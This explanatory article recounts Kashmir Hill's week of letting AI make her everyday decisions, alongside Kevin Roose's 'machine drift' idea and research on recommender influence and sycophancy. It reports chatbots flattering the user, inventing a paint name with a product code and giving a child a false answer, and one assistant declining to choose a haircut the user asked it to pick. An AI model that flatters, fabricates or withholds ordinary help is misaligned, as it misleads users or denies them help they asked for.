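# The "decision holiday": Kashmir Hill's week of letting AI decide, and Kevin Roose's warning about machine drift

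## Who ran the experiment, and Kevin Roose's earlier warning about machine drift

The "decision holiday" was a week in which Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, let AI tools make nearly 100 of her everyday choices, including the paint for her home office. The Times published her account in November 2024 under the headline "I Took a 'Decision Holiday' and Put A.I. in Charge of My Life". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) also credits the article to her in a notice it posted. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the Times, only interviewed her about the week on Hard Fork, the podcast he hosted with the journalist Casey Newton. The week could easily be mistaken for one of Roose's own experiments, because he once spent 30 days weaning himself off his phone with a paid coach and had an AI program write most of a book review for the Times.

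Hill reports mainly on privacy and how technology affects ordinary lives. Her book *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023) is about the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. Roose had been a Times columnist since 2017. In June, Roush (2026) reported in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* that Roose would leave in August to start a media venture about AI with Newton. On his website, Roose now describes himself as a contributing writer at The Atlantic and co-host with Newton of Machine Gods, a twice-weekly podcast made with NPR.

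Roose warned about handing choices to machines more than three years before Hill's week, and he had a different kind of software in mind, the recommendation algorithm. It predicts what people will like or click on and shows it to them without their having to ask. It does this by ranking the items in an existing catalogue, such as songs, films or jackets. One common method uses a listener's past ratings to predict how she would rate a new song. The software finds songs she has rated that other listeners tend to rate the same way as the new one, then takes a weighted average of how far above or below expectation she rated them. If she gave the closest matches a star more than expected, the prediction for the new song goes up by a star.

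Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests. They are a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video from patterns learned in large amounts of data, so they don't need a catalogue to choose from. Someone can tell a chatbot that she has a cabbage, an hour and four people to feed, and get an answer written for that situation. An AI agent also carries out steps itself, such as placing the grocery order.

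The difference matters to Roose's argument because he worried about choices people can miss. Someone who types a question into a chatbot knows she is asking for advice, but a listener whose playlist rolls on to the next song may never notice there was a choice to make.

### Machine drift

Roose set out the idea in *Futureproof* (2021), a book of nine rules for living and working alongside automation. Much of the book is about jobs, but the second rule, "Resist machine drift", concerns what he described to TED (2022) as "internal automation". According to the summary in Admired Leadership's *Futureproof* (2022), he argued that people rely on algorithms to decide which voices matter and which stories deserve attention, and that for those who let machines own their choices, "Who you are is who the machines think you are." In a passage included in Goodreads' *Futureproof Quotes*, he also wondered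 how many of his own beliefs and preferences "were actually mine".

Roose gave a fuller definition in *Caught in a Web* (2022), a talk at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in Sydney. He said machine drift is "when we give over more and more of our decisions to machines", without giving it much thought. He also called it a "passive surrender" and the opposite of self-knowledge.

Roose did not lay the process out in stages, but the examples in his talk fit together as a sequence. It begins with real help. Nobody wants to scroll through an alphabetical list of everything on Netflix, and he readily said that a shorter list is a service. Next comes what he called "algorithmic deference". When a machine's recommendation conflicts with a person's own judgment, she assumes the machine knows something she doesn't and goes along with it. She does this most easily when she was never sure what she wanted,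 such as which brand of dog food to buy or what to watch tonight. Then the habit spreads from music and meals to vacations, what she pays attention to, and how she votes. By that point she may no longer be able to tell her own tastes from those an app gave her.

Roose called drift the first step in losing autonomy because it lets machines influence people "at the preconscious level". A shopper who can turn down a pushy salesman can hardly turn down a suggestion she takes for her own idea. Roose feared that a transfer of authority would follow. He argued that if software comes to understand people's desires and emotional needs better than they do, they will start to defer to it on those as well.

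Roose's opening example complicates this a little. During the pandemic, Spotify put Jimmy Buffett's "Margaritaville" into a playlist it had generated for him, and over the next few years he began taking breaks from work by putting on a Hawaiian shirt and listening to Buffett. He jokingly told this as a story of radicalization, but he also said that the breaks work and that he doesn't care who laughs. A person can be glad to have a taste that came from an algorithm, so the objection to drift has to be either that people don't notice it or that somebody else profits from the steering.

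### Preference mapping

Roose's first remedy is an exercise he called preference mapping, in which people write down every choice they make in a day, however small, and try to work out which were their own and which a machine shaped. He had done it himself a few years earlier. Below is a short example for an imaginary commuter, with several entries adapted from things he mentioned in the talk.

| Choice | How it came about | Whose choice |
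|---|---|---|
| Music at breakfast | She pressed play on the playlist at the top of the screen | App's |
| Route to work | She followed Google Maps, though she prefers the road by the river | App's |
| Lunch | She wanted soup and went to her usual place | Her own |
| Reply to a colleague | She accepted the ending that Gmail suggested | App's |
| New shoes | A website recommended them, and she does like them | Unclear |
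| Evening videos | She picked one, and autoplay started three more | One her own, three the app's |

She can act on the list, for example by taking the river road tomorrow even if it is five minutes slower. Roose turned off YouTube's autoplay and Gmail's suggested endings, and in his book he recommended a daily "human hour" away from all screens. These steps all rely on friction, a small inconvenience that makes a person stop and ask whether she wants the thing.

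The shoes are a harder case because people can forget how they came to like something. At the end of the talk, an audience member asked how anyone could examine preferences whose history they have forgotten. Roose suggested asking "where did I get the idea that I liked this thing?", which he thought people could often answer if they concentrated. But he admitted that he would never find out why he drinks Diet Coke. He said this matters less for soda than for beliefs, such as why a particular issue makes a person angry. That ranking is fair, but a diary of remembered choices is still likely to miss influence that works below awareness.

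### The evidence Roose gave

Part of Roose's evidence was a story about a jacket. He had signed up with a service that asked for his measurements and tastes and mailed him boxes of clothes. He had worn one of its picks, a blue bomber jacket, perhaps a dozen times when he looked in the mirror and realized that he hated it. He told the story in Sydney and in a podcast interview with Parton, *Futureproofing in the Age of Automation*, where he said that the machine's preferences had "overwritten" his own and that the story had not made it into the book. The story is weak evidence, because people also go off clothes they picked out themselves, and nobody can know whether he would have worn a jacket from a shop just as often. But it illustrates how long a person can defer to a machine without noticing.

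In the same interview, Roose borrowed a distinction from a researcher he did not name, between "read your mind" and "change your mind" algorithms. The first kind predicts what people will like from what they liked before, which can be harmless and useful. Problems start when the company has a stake in what it recommends. Spotify gains from songs that keep people in the app and cost it less in royalties, and Netflix gains when subscribers watch its own shows. In Sydney, Roose called this "corrupt personalisation", a term from the technology researcher Christian Sandvig. Both kinds of algorithm look the same to users, who see a row of suggestions under their name.

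At an earlier event, someone had suggested to Roose that this was just advertising. He answered that a viewer who sees pants in a television commercial can think they are for somebody else, but a system that claims to know her keeps telling her that these pants are for her. He thinks people lower their guard because they believe the advice is personal.

Researchers can test that belief, and the strongest support Roose cited comes from a University of Minnesota experiment. By his account, the researchers gave students a list of songs rated one to five stars, said the ratings were personalized, and asked what the students would pay. The researchers had tampered with the ratings. They then made the students listen to the songs in full and asked again, expecting the ratings to stop influencing their answers. Instead, Roose said, the recommendations "overrode" the students' own tastes.

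Gediminas Adomavicius and three colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 169 college students and published the results as *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018). They summarized the work for general readers in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, which Low (2018) reposted on his blog as *How Digital Recommendation Engines Shape Consumer Preferences*. Participants named a price between 0 and 99 cents for each song, believing that the star rating beside it predicted how much they would like it. The percentages below come from the magazine article. The amounts in cents come from regressions in the paper's appendix, which separate the effect of the rating shown on the screen from the effect of the rating that the researchers' algorithm actually predicted for that listener.

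| Experiment | Stars on the screen | Listening to samples | Rise in price per extra star shown | Cents per star shown | Cents per star of predicted taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Optional | 12–17% | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | Real predictions with a random error of up to 1.5 stars | Optional | 10–13% | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 | Random | Required | 8–12% | 2.0 | 8.5 |

Roose is right about the main result, that made-up star ratings changed how much people would pay for music, even when they had just heard it. But he gets two details wrong. The students in the listening experiment heard samples, not whole songs, and that experiment was a separate study, not a second round of pricing by the same group.

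"Overrode" is the bigger problem. In the listening experiment, an extra star on the screen added about 2 cents to the price, while an extra star in the prediction of the listener's own taste added about 8.5 cents. The prediction is only an estimate, off from students' actual ratings by about 0.78 of a star on average, but the gap is wide. The students went mostly by their own taste, though the stars influenced them, which contradicts Roose's claim to TED that they trusted the stars more than their own taste and experience.

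The same researchers' review of their work, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), gives Roose's warning about drift some support. Raising or lowering a displayed prediction by one star shifted people's own ratings by about 0.35 of a star in the same direction, for films, TV shows, songs and jokes. Those ratings then go back into the system as evidence of what people like and shape the next recommendations, so a small nudge could plausibly build on itself. But when the researchers showed people a list of top picks without stars or scores, they found no discernible bias in how people judged the items afterward. Autoplay and an endless feed are closer to that list than to a page of star ratings, so they may well determine what a person watches without changing how much she likes it. According to the review, most studies also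 measured only immediate effects, whereas drift would happen over years.

*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) tests deference more directly. People rated songs they already knew they liked or disliked, after a system had told them which to expect. A "like" cue raised their ratings of songs they disliked, and a "dislike" cue lowered their ratings of songs they liked. The researchers also varied how often the system was right. "Dislike" cues lowered ratings more when the system was right 80% of the time than when it was right 20% of the time, but accuracy made no detectable difference for "like" cues. So trust increased the system's influence, as Roose would expect, but only for "dislike" cues, and people still rated the songs they liked well above the ones they didn't.

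### Can individuals resist it?

In *Robot rules*, his September 2021 review of *Futureproof* for Australian Book Review, Joshua Krook objected less to Roose's diagnosis than to his remedy. He wrote that Roose puts the weight of economic upheaval and "billion-dollar algorithmic manipulation" on individuals, and "That kind of weight would crush anyone." Krook compared the book to Jordan Peterson's *12 Rules for Life*, in which people who follow the rules are saved and those who break them deserve what happens to them. He also asked how anyone was supposed to resist machine drift. People have built their whole lives around their devices, he argued, so "unplugging is not a realistic solution".

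The two men agree on unplugging. Roose told Parton in 2022 that asking people to give up smartphones, Spotify or YouTube would be unrealistic and would not help. He noted that he had called the relevant chapter "Demote Your Devices", not "Get Rid of Your Devices". He wanted the phone to go back to being an assistant after some years as the boss. He had similarly asked in an interview for Willamette Week's *The Pandemic Has Us Hurtling Toward an Era of Automation* (2021), "Am I Netflix's boss, or is Netflix my boss?"

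Krook's complaint that Roose leaves most of the work to the user is better founded. *Futureproof* calls for large public programs, but to cushion people who lose their jobs. Roose's remedies for drift are mostly things a person does alone, such as making a list or changing settings. When a member of the Sydney audience asked whether the companies were the real issue, Roose agreed at once, and said that every "machine" in his talk should carry an asterisk explaining that humans built it and oversee it, mostly for commercial ends. He favored a national privacy law in the United States and rules forcing platforms to open up their data, but he was not "a regulation-first proponent" because he thought technology moved too fast for regulators to keep up.

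Krook overreaches when he adds that the error is "to believe that we have any agency at all". The Minnesota students saw made-up ratings that they had good reason to think were about them, yet they still priced the songs mainly by what they liked.

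## What Kashmir Hill handed over, and how the chatbots did

For one week Hill let generative AI decide what her family ate, what she wore, how she cut her hair and how she entertained her daughters, aged four and seven. In her article, she called the experiment "admittedly ridiculous" and wrote that she wanted to see how the technology might affect harried parents. She gave Roose and Newton a broader reason in Hard Fork's *What Trump 2.0 Means for Tech + A.I. Made Me Basic* (2024). Companies were spending billions on generative AI, which she had hardly used, and she wondered when people would stop making their own decisions because they assumed the tools knew better. She had seen something like this happen with maps. In a later radio interview, Fresh Air's *What happens when artificial intelligence quietly reshapes our lives?*, she recalled that when she swapped her smartphone for a flip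 phone for a month, she couldn't find her way anywhere more than ten minutes' drive from home.

Hill's worry resembles Roose's worry about deference. Her week can show how good the advice was and what it was like to follow it, but not whether she would have drifted into following it without noticing, because she had to ask for every decision.

### The setup

Hill began with a spreadsheet of apps that advertised generative AI for parenting, fashion or remodeling, and she bought a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. She used two dozen tools for nearly 100 decisions but relied mostly on ChatGPT. She told Hard Fork that it was the best and most flexible of them, and said on Fresh Air that it was "game to make all my decisions for me". The results therefore largely test one product, which she favored partly because it readily made decisions for her.

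She told the chatbots that she was a journalist running an experiment and that she had a family, but little else, because she wanted to use them as an ordinary consumer would. They picked up other details during the week, such as a nephew's name and the family's habit of avoiding sugar on weekdays. When she asked for a description of Kashmir Hill, the answer mentioned the experiment, because the software had inferred her identity without being told. She worried that her chats had leaked, so she had her husband ask the same question, but his answer didn't mention the experiment.

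Hill also had to carry out the decisions herself. "I'm kind of the agent of the AI," she said on the podcast. She could veto a decision at any step, and sometimes did.

Hill didn't spend a comparison week following a friend's advice or tossing a coin, and she and the people around her judged how things turned out. A good result, such as a paint color she likes, shows that the advice was usable, but she might have done just as well without it. The failures are a little more informative, because a single one is enough to show that a tool can go wrong in that way, though not how often it does.

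### Meals, schedules and children's questions

Hill told ChatGPT to decide what the family would eat and what she would cook, and asked for a shopping list sorted by section of the store. Within seconds she had about 50 items, including salmon, quinoa, sweet potatoes and Greek yogurt. She and her husband usually spend days going back and forth over the list, so this saved them time. ChatGPT was less useful when she sent a photo of her cart and asked whether they had forgotten anything. It couldn't make out everything in the picture, so it repeated parts of the list and told her to double-check.

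The meal plan had Hill cooking three elaborate meals a day, which would suit someone with far more free time. On a normal workday, she told Fresh Air, she is lucky to have toast or cereal for breakfast and a bowl of chips for lunch. When she asked for snacks, she got almonds and dark chocolate. The schedule also included an hour of exercise a day, stretch breaks at work and a storytelling game in the evening. She also got advice to dress up and wear a little makeup at night, and one of the Hard Fork hosts doubted that chatbots tell husbands to do the same for their wives.

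Hill guessed that the companies had collected too much text from wellness influencers, or more generally that people show their best selves online and the chatbots learn from that. This is plausible, but she couldn't test it. OpenAI's guidance may also have contributed, since Hill noted that one of its main instructions to ChatGPT is to "benefit humanity".

Hill's daughters loved ChatGPT's voice mode. They wanted to name it and made toilet jokes until it proposed "Spark", which stuck. The four-year-old asked why trees have leaves, why birds fly and why computers have screens, and it kept answering. One of its answers was a hallucination, a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. A daughter had asked how raising the middle finger alone differs from raising it with the thumb out. ChatGPT correctly called the first gesture rude, but it said the second was a friendly sign meaning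 "chill out", and she started making it at her mother. Hill knew the answer was wrong and found it funny, but a child can't easily tell it from the answers about leaves and birds.

### The office paint

Hill had wanted to repaint her home office for more than a year but couldn't settle on a color. She gave a photo of the room to the chatbots and to a remodeling app. Their top suggestion was taupe, followed by sage and terra cotta. At the store she photographed the many shades of sage, asked ChatGPT to choose among them, and bought five samples. She painted a stripe of each on the wall and sent ChatGPT a selfie with the stripes behind her, since the wall would be her background on video calls. It picked "Secluded Woods."

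The paint's real name was Brisk Olive. ChatGPT had made up the other name and listed it with a product code. The mistake did no harm because Hill had the sample in front of her, but it could have mattered if an AI agent had been ordering the paint by name.

Joanne Jang, who was responsible at OpenAI for how ChatGPT interacts with users, looked "mildly horrified" when Hill told her about the paint, and compared it to asking a "random stranger down the road". Jang said the behavior of such models was still an "ongoing science". Hill told Hard Fork that people at Anthropic had seemed horrified by the experiment too, which struck her as odd given what these companies are trying to build.

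Jang's comparison is fair, as is that of Judith Donath of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who likened AI decision-making to a coin flip. But Hill had been stuck for more than a year, so almost any way of deciding would have helped, and by the end she was choosing among five samples she could see on her own wall. Months later she was still very happy with the color, and her husband agreed that it was the best of the five. A stranger or a coin might have served her equally well, so her satisfaction is little evidence that ChatGPT is good at choosing colors.

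### The haircut and the clothes

Hill told ChatGPT that she wanted an easy hairstyle. It recommended a textured bob, which it described as "professional and polished" and popular with celebrities. She had her hair cut that way and got compliments on it, but later called the cut very average. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, told Hill that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to give "the average of what everyone wants". Askell had a kind of mullet with baby bangs and did not think AI would have chosen it for her.

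The bob was a sensible answer to what Hill had asked. If an adviser knows only that a woman wants an easy haircut, the safest suggestion is one that suits most people. The clothes, however, suggest that Hill's saying so little about herself was not the reason she got average advice.

Hill had uploaded photos of her wardrobe to an app called Style DNA, which also scanned her face and assigned her a style and color palette. It rated most of her clothes as a poor match, including some of her favorites, and kept putting a pair of light denim shorts and a fluorescent orange exercise shirt into almost every outfit. She refused to wear the shirt to the office under a black blazer. At the clothing chain J. Crew, she sent the app a mirror selfie of each thing she tried on. It rejected most of them but gave a "100% match" to an olive knit tank top and dark high-waisted jeans.

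Her more stylish colleagues made fun of the result. One said it looked like she had bought the set off a mannequin, and another called it "mannequin core". The app had a scan of her face and pictures of her clothes, but its recommendation was still generic. The data may have been the wrong kind, because a face scan doesn't show which clothes a person loves or why. Sandra Matz, a Columbia Business School professor who studies how algorithms influence behavior, told Hill that one of her biggest worries about handing choices to AI was its "potential to make us super boring".

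### A hotel, a round of golf and some grout

Hill left the family trip out of her article but described it on Hard Fork. She asked the assistants where to go, and they sent the family to a very expensive hotel in a nearby town. An acquaintance the family met there was surprised that they were at the fanciest place in town. Hill wondered whether the hotel had found a way to get the chatbots to recommend it, so she asked researchers who study the practice. They told her the hotel simply had good reviews, though they had managed to manipulate some chatbots' answers in their own research.

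When her husband wanted to go golfing with a friend, Hill asked the assistants about it. They approved and said that supporting a partner's interests is good for a relationship. But without information about the family's other plans that day or how often he plays, a chatbot has little basis for that advice.

Hill sent ChatGPT a photo of discolored grout in her shower and asked what was going wrong. She told Fresh Air that household repairs have been her main use for it since, and that it is very good at diagnosing such problems, as far as she can tell from further research online. Repair questions, unlike questions about haircuts, have answers she can check.

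### Why Claude objected and ChatGPT went along

Google's Gemini was businesslike, and Microsoft's Copilot ended every exchange with another question, as if to keep the conversation going. Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot to object when Hill explained what she was doing. It called the experiment a bad idea because AI makes mistakes and because she would be handing over so much information and control. It also brought up free will.

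Claude answered Hill's questions during the week, but it would not always choose for her. When she asked about her haircut, it said it couldn't make the decision and listed factors to weigh, such as how much time she wanted to spend on her hair. That answer is nearly useless to someone who wants a break from deciding, though it is better than "get a bob" for someone worried about gradually deferring to AI. Hill liked that Claude pushed back and compared it to Hermione Granger, the conscientious student in the Harry Potter books, but she used ChatGPT more.

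Hill told Fresh Air that Claude's reluctance came from its training. Askell, whose job is to fine-tune Claude's personality, had tried to make it honest and willing to disagree, to counter sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Hill had seen plenty of sycophancy during the week. She said that living with the chatbots was like having a "personal hype man", and that whatever she asked, they seemed inclined to "get to yes". She attributed this to a stage of training in which people pick the best of several answers to the same question. They tend to prefer answers that are nice to them, so the chatbot learns to be nice.

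*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. Developers use the human ratings to train a reward model, a second system that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In the idealized case, this adjustment multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the training favors high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With β at 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the chatbot agrees about 40% of the time. If corrections score higher, the same process makes the chatbot less sycophantic.

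The researchers tested which kind of answer reward models favor. For each question in which a user had expressed a false belief, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Training would therefore encourage flattery on a large minority of the questions but discourage it on most.

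The ratings themselves also make Hill's explanation seem too simple. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings. In the set with the strongest overall lean toward agreement, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. In the set with the weakest lean, the gap was only 1.5 points. People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not a problem. But when users of one public site made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer reached 23.4 points.

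Models also seem to learn some of their flattery before they are trained on ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Models learn to imitate example conversations before they learn from ratings, and after that earlier stage, the three models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after the ratings stage. However, larger models that had themselves been trained on ratings wrote many of the example conversations, so the small models may have picked up the raters' tastes from those examples.

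Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the stage at which sycophancy appears depends on which behavior is measured. After only their initial training on large amounts of text, models already leaned toward an answer the user suggested in the question. They mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, but every version with further training gave way more often. In one family of models, this giving way was worst after training on example conversations, and the ratings stage reduced it. Hill's explanation is therefore right about one cause, but chatbots apparently learn much of their sycophancy from other material.

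These studies mostly test whether a model agrees with a claim, but many of Hill's questions contained no claim. If she hadn't named a favorite color, for example, a chatbot couldn't flatter her by endorsing it. Sycophancy fits the chatbots' cheerful consent to the experiment better than it fits their choice of taupe. It doesn't fit Style DNA at all, since that app told Hill her clothes were wrong.

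Hill may also have seen less flattery than other users would, because she told the chatbots so little about herself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message and measured how often 14 models agreed when they shouldn't have. The rate rose by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for one version of Claude to 21.4 for a small version of GPT-4o. Users who tell a chatbot more about themselves might get less generic advice, but they could also get more flattery.

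### Messages in Hill's name

Hill also tried to have AI stand in for her, and this went much worse than asking it for advice. She cloned her voice with ElevenLabs, hoping it could read her daughters the long chapters of the fourth Harry Potter book. The cloning was "disturbingly easy", but the service immediately flagged the reading as a copyright violation, so the attempt doesn't show whether the voice would have been any good.

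Hill made the video avatar with Synthesia, another AI service, by reading a short script into her laptop camera. She then used it to turn one of her articles into a TikTok video. The script was wooden, she found the avatar's exaggerated movements creepy, and the video got about 100 views. She also used the avatar to send her mother a loving message that AI had written. Her mother was appalled and wrote back that Hill had seemed "so phony" and that she had thought Hill was angry with her.

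Hill could ignore advice, for instance by leaving the orange shirt in a drawer, but her mother received the video just as the software had made it. The written messages were also recognizably artificial, with gushing phrases such as "Stay awesome". When Hill's husband got an affectionate text telling him to go ahead and play golf, he knew at once that she hadn't written it.

Hill also let AI write a message telling her mother-in-law that she was welcome to come over, which was true. Her mother-in-law told Hill that she had been delighted and had "felt so loved" until it occurred to her that AI might have written it. Better software might have fixed the TikTok video, but it wouldn't have helped here, because her mother-in-law cared whether Hill had written the message herself.

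## What Hill and Roose concluded about deferring to AI

### Hill's verdict

When the week ended, Hill was "happy to take back control of my life". She wrote that AI had made decent decisions faster than she would have and had made no terrible mistakes, but that it hadn't wowed her. On Hard Fork she called the week "meh" and said she didn't expect to outsource her decisions again. She planned to keep using chatbots mainly as a more powerful and efficient Google search.

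Hill told Fresh Air that she is sometimes bad at making up her mind, and that AI "freed me of decision paralysis". It also made her feel like "a mediocre version of myself". Yet on Hard Fork she said that with daily yoga and home-cooked meals she had been her "best self in a way", and that her husband seemed to like her a lot that week. Both descriptions can be true, because the chatbots steered her toward habits that nearly everyone admires but that don't make a person distinctive.

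Hill also worried about losing skills. Besides forgetting how to get around her own town, she thinks her math got worse once she had a calculator, and she noted that people blame Google for their poorer memories. Professors she had interviewed pointed out that schools still teach arithmetic so that students understand it before they hand it to a machine. Schools don't teach everyday choices such as what to have for dinner. The comparison with maps is limited, though, because a driver without her phone soon finds out whether she can still get home, while someone who has let a chatbot choose for years has no such test. It also isn't clear that picking a paint color is a skill that fades.

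By 2025 Hill was thinking more about what AI might do to relationships. She told Fresh Air that she doesn't want to live in a world where everybody filters every decision through AI or turns to it for every message. She worried less that AI would replace people than that it would come between them, with people losing a shared sense of reality as each talks to a flattering chatbot. Judith Donath raised a similar concern in the Berkman Klein Center's notice about Hill's article, saying that a companion who is always available and always on a person's side "starts to replace the need to have friends". The main support for this worry from Hill's week is the messages AI wrote to her family in her name.

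### The conversation on Hard Fork

On the podcast, one of the hosts said that being average might be an improvement, since he is bad at many tasks. Hill answered that she had felt very boring by the end of the week. Roose wondered whether chatbots would need a setting for "do not make me the statistical average" of everyone in his demographic group.

As Newton's joke suggests, people who ask a chatbot for something that isn't average still haven't said what they would like instead. A thousand people who ask for an interesting haircut may all get the same one. To do better, they have to know what they like and describe it.

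Roose made much the same point about taste. He distinguished annoying chores from choices that go to the core of someone's personality and values, and he worried that people would outsource their taste as well as their chores. He expected people who know what they like, and can ask AI for it, to have "a big leg up" on those who accept whatever it suggests. He had long recommended self-knowledge. Jarvis (2022), in *Age of the machines*, reported that "Know Thyself" was one of the three remedies in Roose's Sydney talk, where he presented it as a defense against algorithms. On the podcast, he also described it as a way to get better work out of AI.

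His distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because people care about different choices. Paint is a matter of taste, but Hill was glad to have help with it. Someone who doesn't care about clothes loses little by wearing what an app picks.

Newton suggested that Hill use chatbots "more like a coach than an executive". He was learning to meditate with Claude's help. When a session went badly, he told Claude and it suggested something new to try, but he made the decisions. This approach leaves the final choice to the user, though a chatbot can still influence that choice through the options it mentions. Hill's chatbots, for example, had already steered her away from blue by the time she stood in front of her five stripes of green.

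One speaker, who must have been Roose, was using AI to choose among the Times's vision and dental insurance plans. Newton doesn't work at the Times, and the speaker had been using these tools for almost two years, which Hill had not. He uploaded the plan documents and asked for help thinking them through. This is a better use of AI than choosing a haircut, because comparing plans is tedious and he could check the answer against the documents.

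One of the hosts called Hill's week a preview of AI agents, which he thought would soon be able to buy the groceries. Hill could easily imagine that. An agent that orders and pays would leave her fewer chances to object.

One host also thought everyday advice from AI might get worse, because businesses would learn to manipulate the chatbots and advertisers would pay to influence their answers. The other agreed that this would happen but hoped that competition from open-source models, which people could use without ads, would restrain the companies. That would work only if people noticed the influence and switched. Noticing it may be hard, since Hill had needed researchers to settle her suspicions about the hotel.

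### Is a chatbot better than a coin flip?

Donath compared AI to a coin flip because users don't know where the advice comes from. She said humans once supplied the ideas, but "it's been turned into chum".

Numbers make her comparison easier to judge. Suppose 1,000 people must each choose one of five paint colors. Left to themselves, 400 would pick sage and 150 would pick each of the others. One such group rolls a die instead, rerolling any six. Another asks the same chatbot, which knows nothing about their tastes and recommends sage 70% of the time, taupe 15% and each of the other colors 5%. These percentages are invented, but they reflect the pull toward a typical answer that Amanda Askell described to Hill.

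| Expected result | Die | Chatbot | Own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 200 | 700 | 400 |
| Taupe | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Terra cotta | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Blue | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| White | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| People who get their favorite | 200 | 325 | 1,000 |
| Chance that two people match | 20% | 52% | 25% |

With the chatbot, 325 people get their favorite color, compared with 200 with the die. They include 280 of the 400 who like sage best and 45 people who prefer other colors. But the chatbot also makes the offices much more alike. Two people who asked it have a 52% chance of getting the same color, about twice the chance if they had chosen for themselves.

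If the chatbot always recommended sage, 400 people would get their favorite color, and no adviser who didn't know their tastes could expect to do better. But all 1,000 offices would be the same color. So advice that is reasonable for each person can still make a population dull, and Hill's complaint about being average doesn't mean the chatbots advised her badly.

This advantage over the die depends on the chatbot favoring a color that people like. If it recommended terra cotta 70% of the time and sage 5%, about 163 people would get their favorite, fewer than with the die. We can't tell from Hill's one office which case is closer to the truth.

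But Donath's comparison leaves out most of what the chatbots did for Hill. A coin can only choose between options somebody has already listed. It can't write a shopping list or diagnose discolored grout. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Hill that people expect generative AI to help them innovate but that its "real ability" is efficiency. His description fits her week better, because she got ordinary answers quickly, which is more useful for a shopping list than for a haircut.

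One advantage of flipping a coin is that everyone knows the result is random, so a person who dislikes it can ignore it without wondering whether it was the better choice. Reasons like those ChatGPT gave for the bob can help someone decide, but they also make a generic suggestion sound carefully considered.

### The week compared with machine drift

Neither Hill nor Roose brought up machine drift on the podcast, and Hill's week differed from it. Drift is gradual and goes unnoticed, whereas Hill deliberately handed over her choices all at once, told everyone involved, and stopped after a week. She didn't need preference mapping because she already knew which choices she had given to AI.

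Hill's week shows that someone who is paying attention can notice her choices becoming generic and start making them herself again, though it can't show whether people drift. But Hill was a reporter looking for effects to write about, and she had stylish colleagues to tell her that she looked like a mannequin. Someone who takes a little more advice from AI each month may have neither advantage, and may eventually have no clear memory of how she used to choose.

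Hill's week is not reassuring just because nothing went badly wrong. A user of the forum LessWrong argues in *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* that good advice drives the habit of delegating, because each success makes the next request easier. The author gives this about an 80% chance of being right, based mostly on watching their own week, so it is a hypothesis. If it is right, terrible advice would have protected Hill from that habit better than the decent advice she got.

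A listener named Katia described something much closer to drift in Hard Fork's *The Tech Behind Signalgate* (2025), an episode that ended with listeners' views on whether AI was making them dumber. While working on her master's thesis, she first used Cursor, an AI coding tool, only for small tasks. As the deadline approached, she used it more and more. "The speed was intoxicating," she wrote. She went from checking every line of code to running automatic bug fixes without understanding the problems.

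Katia's story is one person's recollection, but it complicates the contrast between chatbots and recommendation algorithms. She knew every time that she was using AI, yet she came to hand over more and check less. Roose's own habits may have changed in a similar way. In his remark about insurance, he said that when he has a decision to make, "I almost instinctively go to AI now". He was still asking for help rather than a verdict, and he had good reason to find the tools useful, but preference mapping is supposed to catch habits that have become instinctive.

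### What Roose has said since

In the March 2025 episode, Roose said that the kind of "mental outsourcing" Katia described worried him. He suggested asking, before giving a task to AI, which of two kinds of lifting it resembles. A warehouse worker who wants to move a box should use a forklift, but someone lifting weights in a gym wants to get stronger, and a forklift would defeat the purpose.

The test works well for homework but less well for navigation. A driver using a map app only wants to reach the store, but finding her own way would also maintain a skill she may need later. The test is also little help with matters of taste. People don't choose haircuts to get better at choosing them, so the test would let Hill delegate hers, even though Roose had used her week to argue that taste was worth keeping. Newton also raised a practical problem. If employers expect more work because AI is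 available, people may have no time for the weightlifting, however much they value it.

Roose also said in that episode that he usually thinks of AI as "a flattener of creative ideas". He was responding to an email from Andrew Fano, who teaches MBA students at Northwestern University and had let only some of his class use computers. The students with chatbots presented more outlandish ideas. Fano noticed that the other students had thought of many of the same ideas but rejected them, and he suspected that AI had made people bolder because they could blame it for a silly suggestion. If so, AI can sometimes make people willing to share a wider range of ideas, even when it adds few new ones.

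Later in 2025, Roose sounded less worried about AI's errors than about people thinking less. In a conversation with Newton for the Times, he called hallucinations "basically a skill issue" that people can overcome by spending time with the tools and not treating them as infallible. He thought AI should be compared with a "comparable smart human", not held to perfect accuracy. Peter Greene, a longtime English teacher, quoted these remarks in Curmudgucation's *AI, Facing the Dark, and Human Sparknotes* and objected that catching a chatbot's mistakes takes real expertise, not intuition. He asked what will happen when people who have relied on AI all their lives lack that expertise. The objection is strong because Roose's safeguard depends on knowledge that machine drift could erode.

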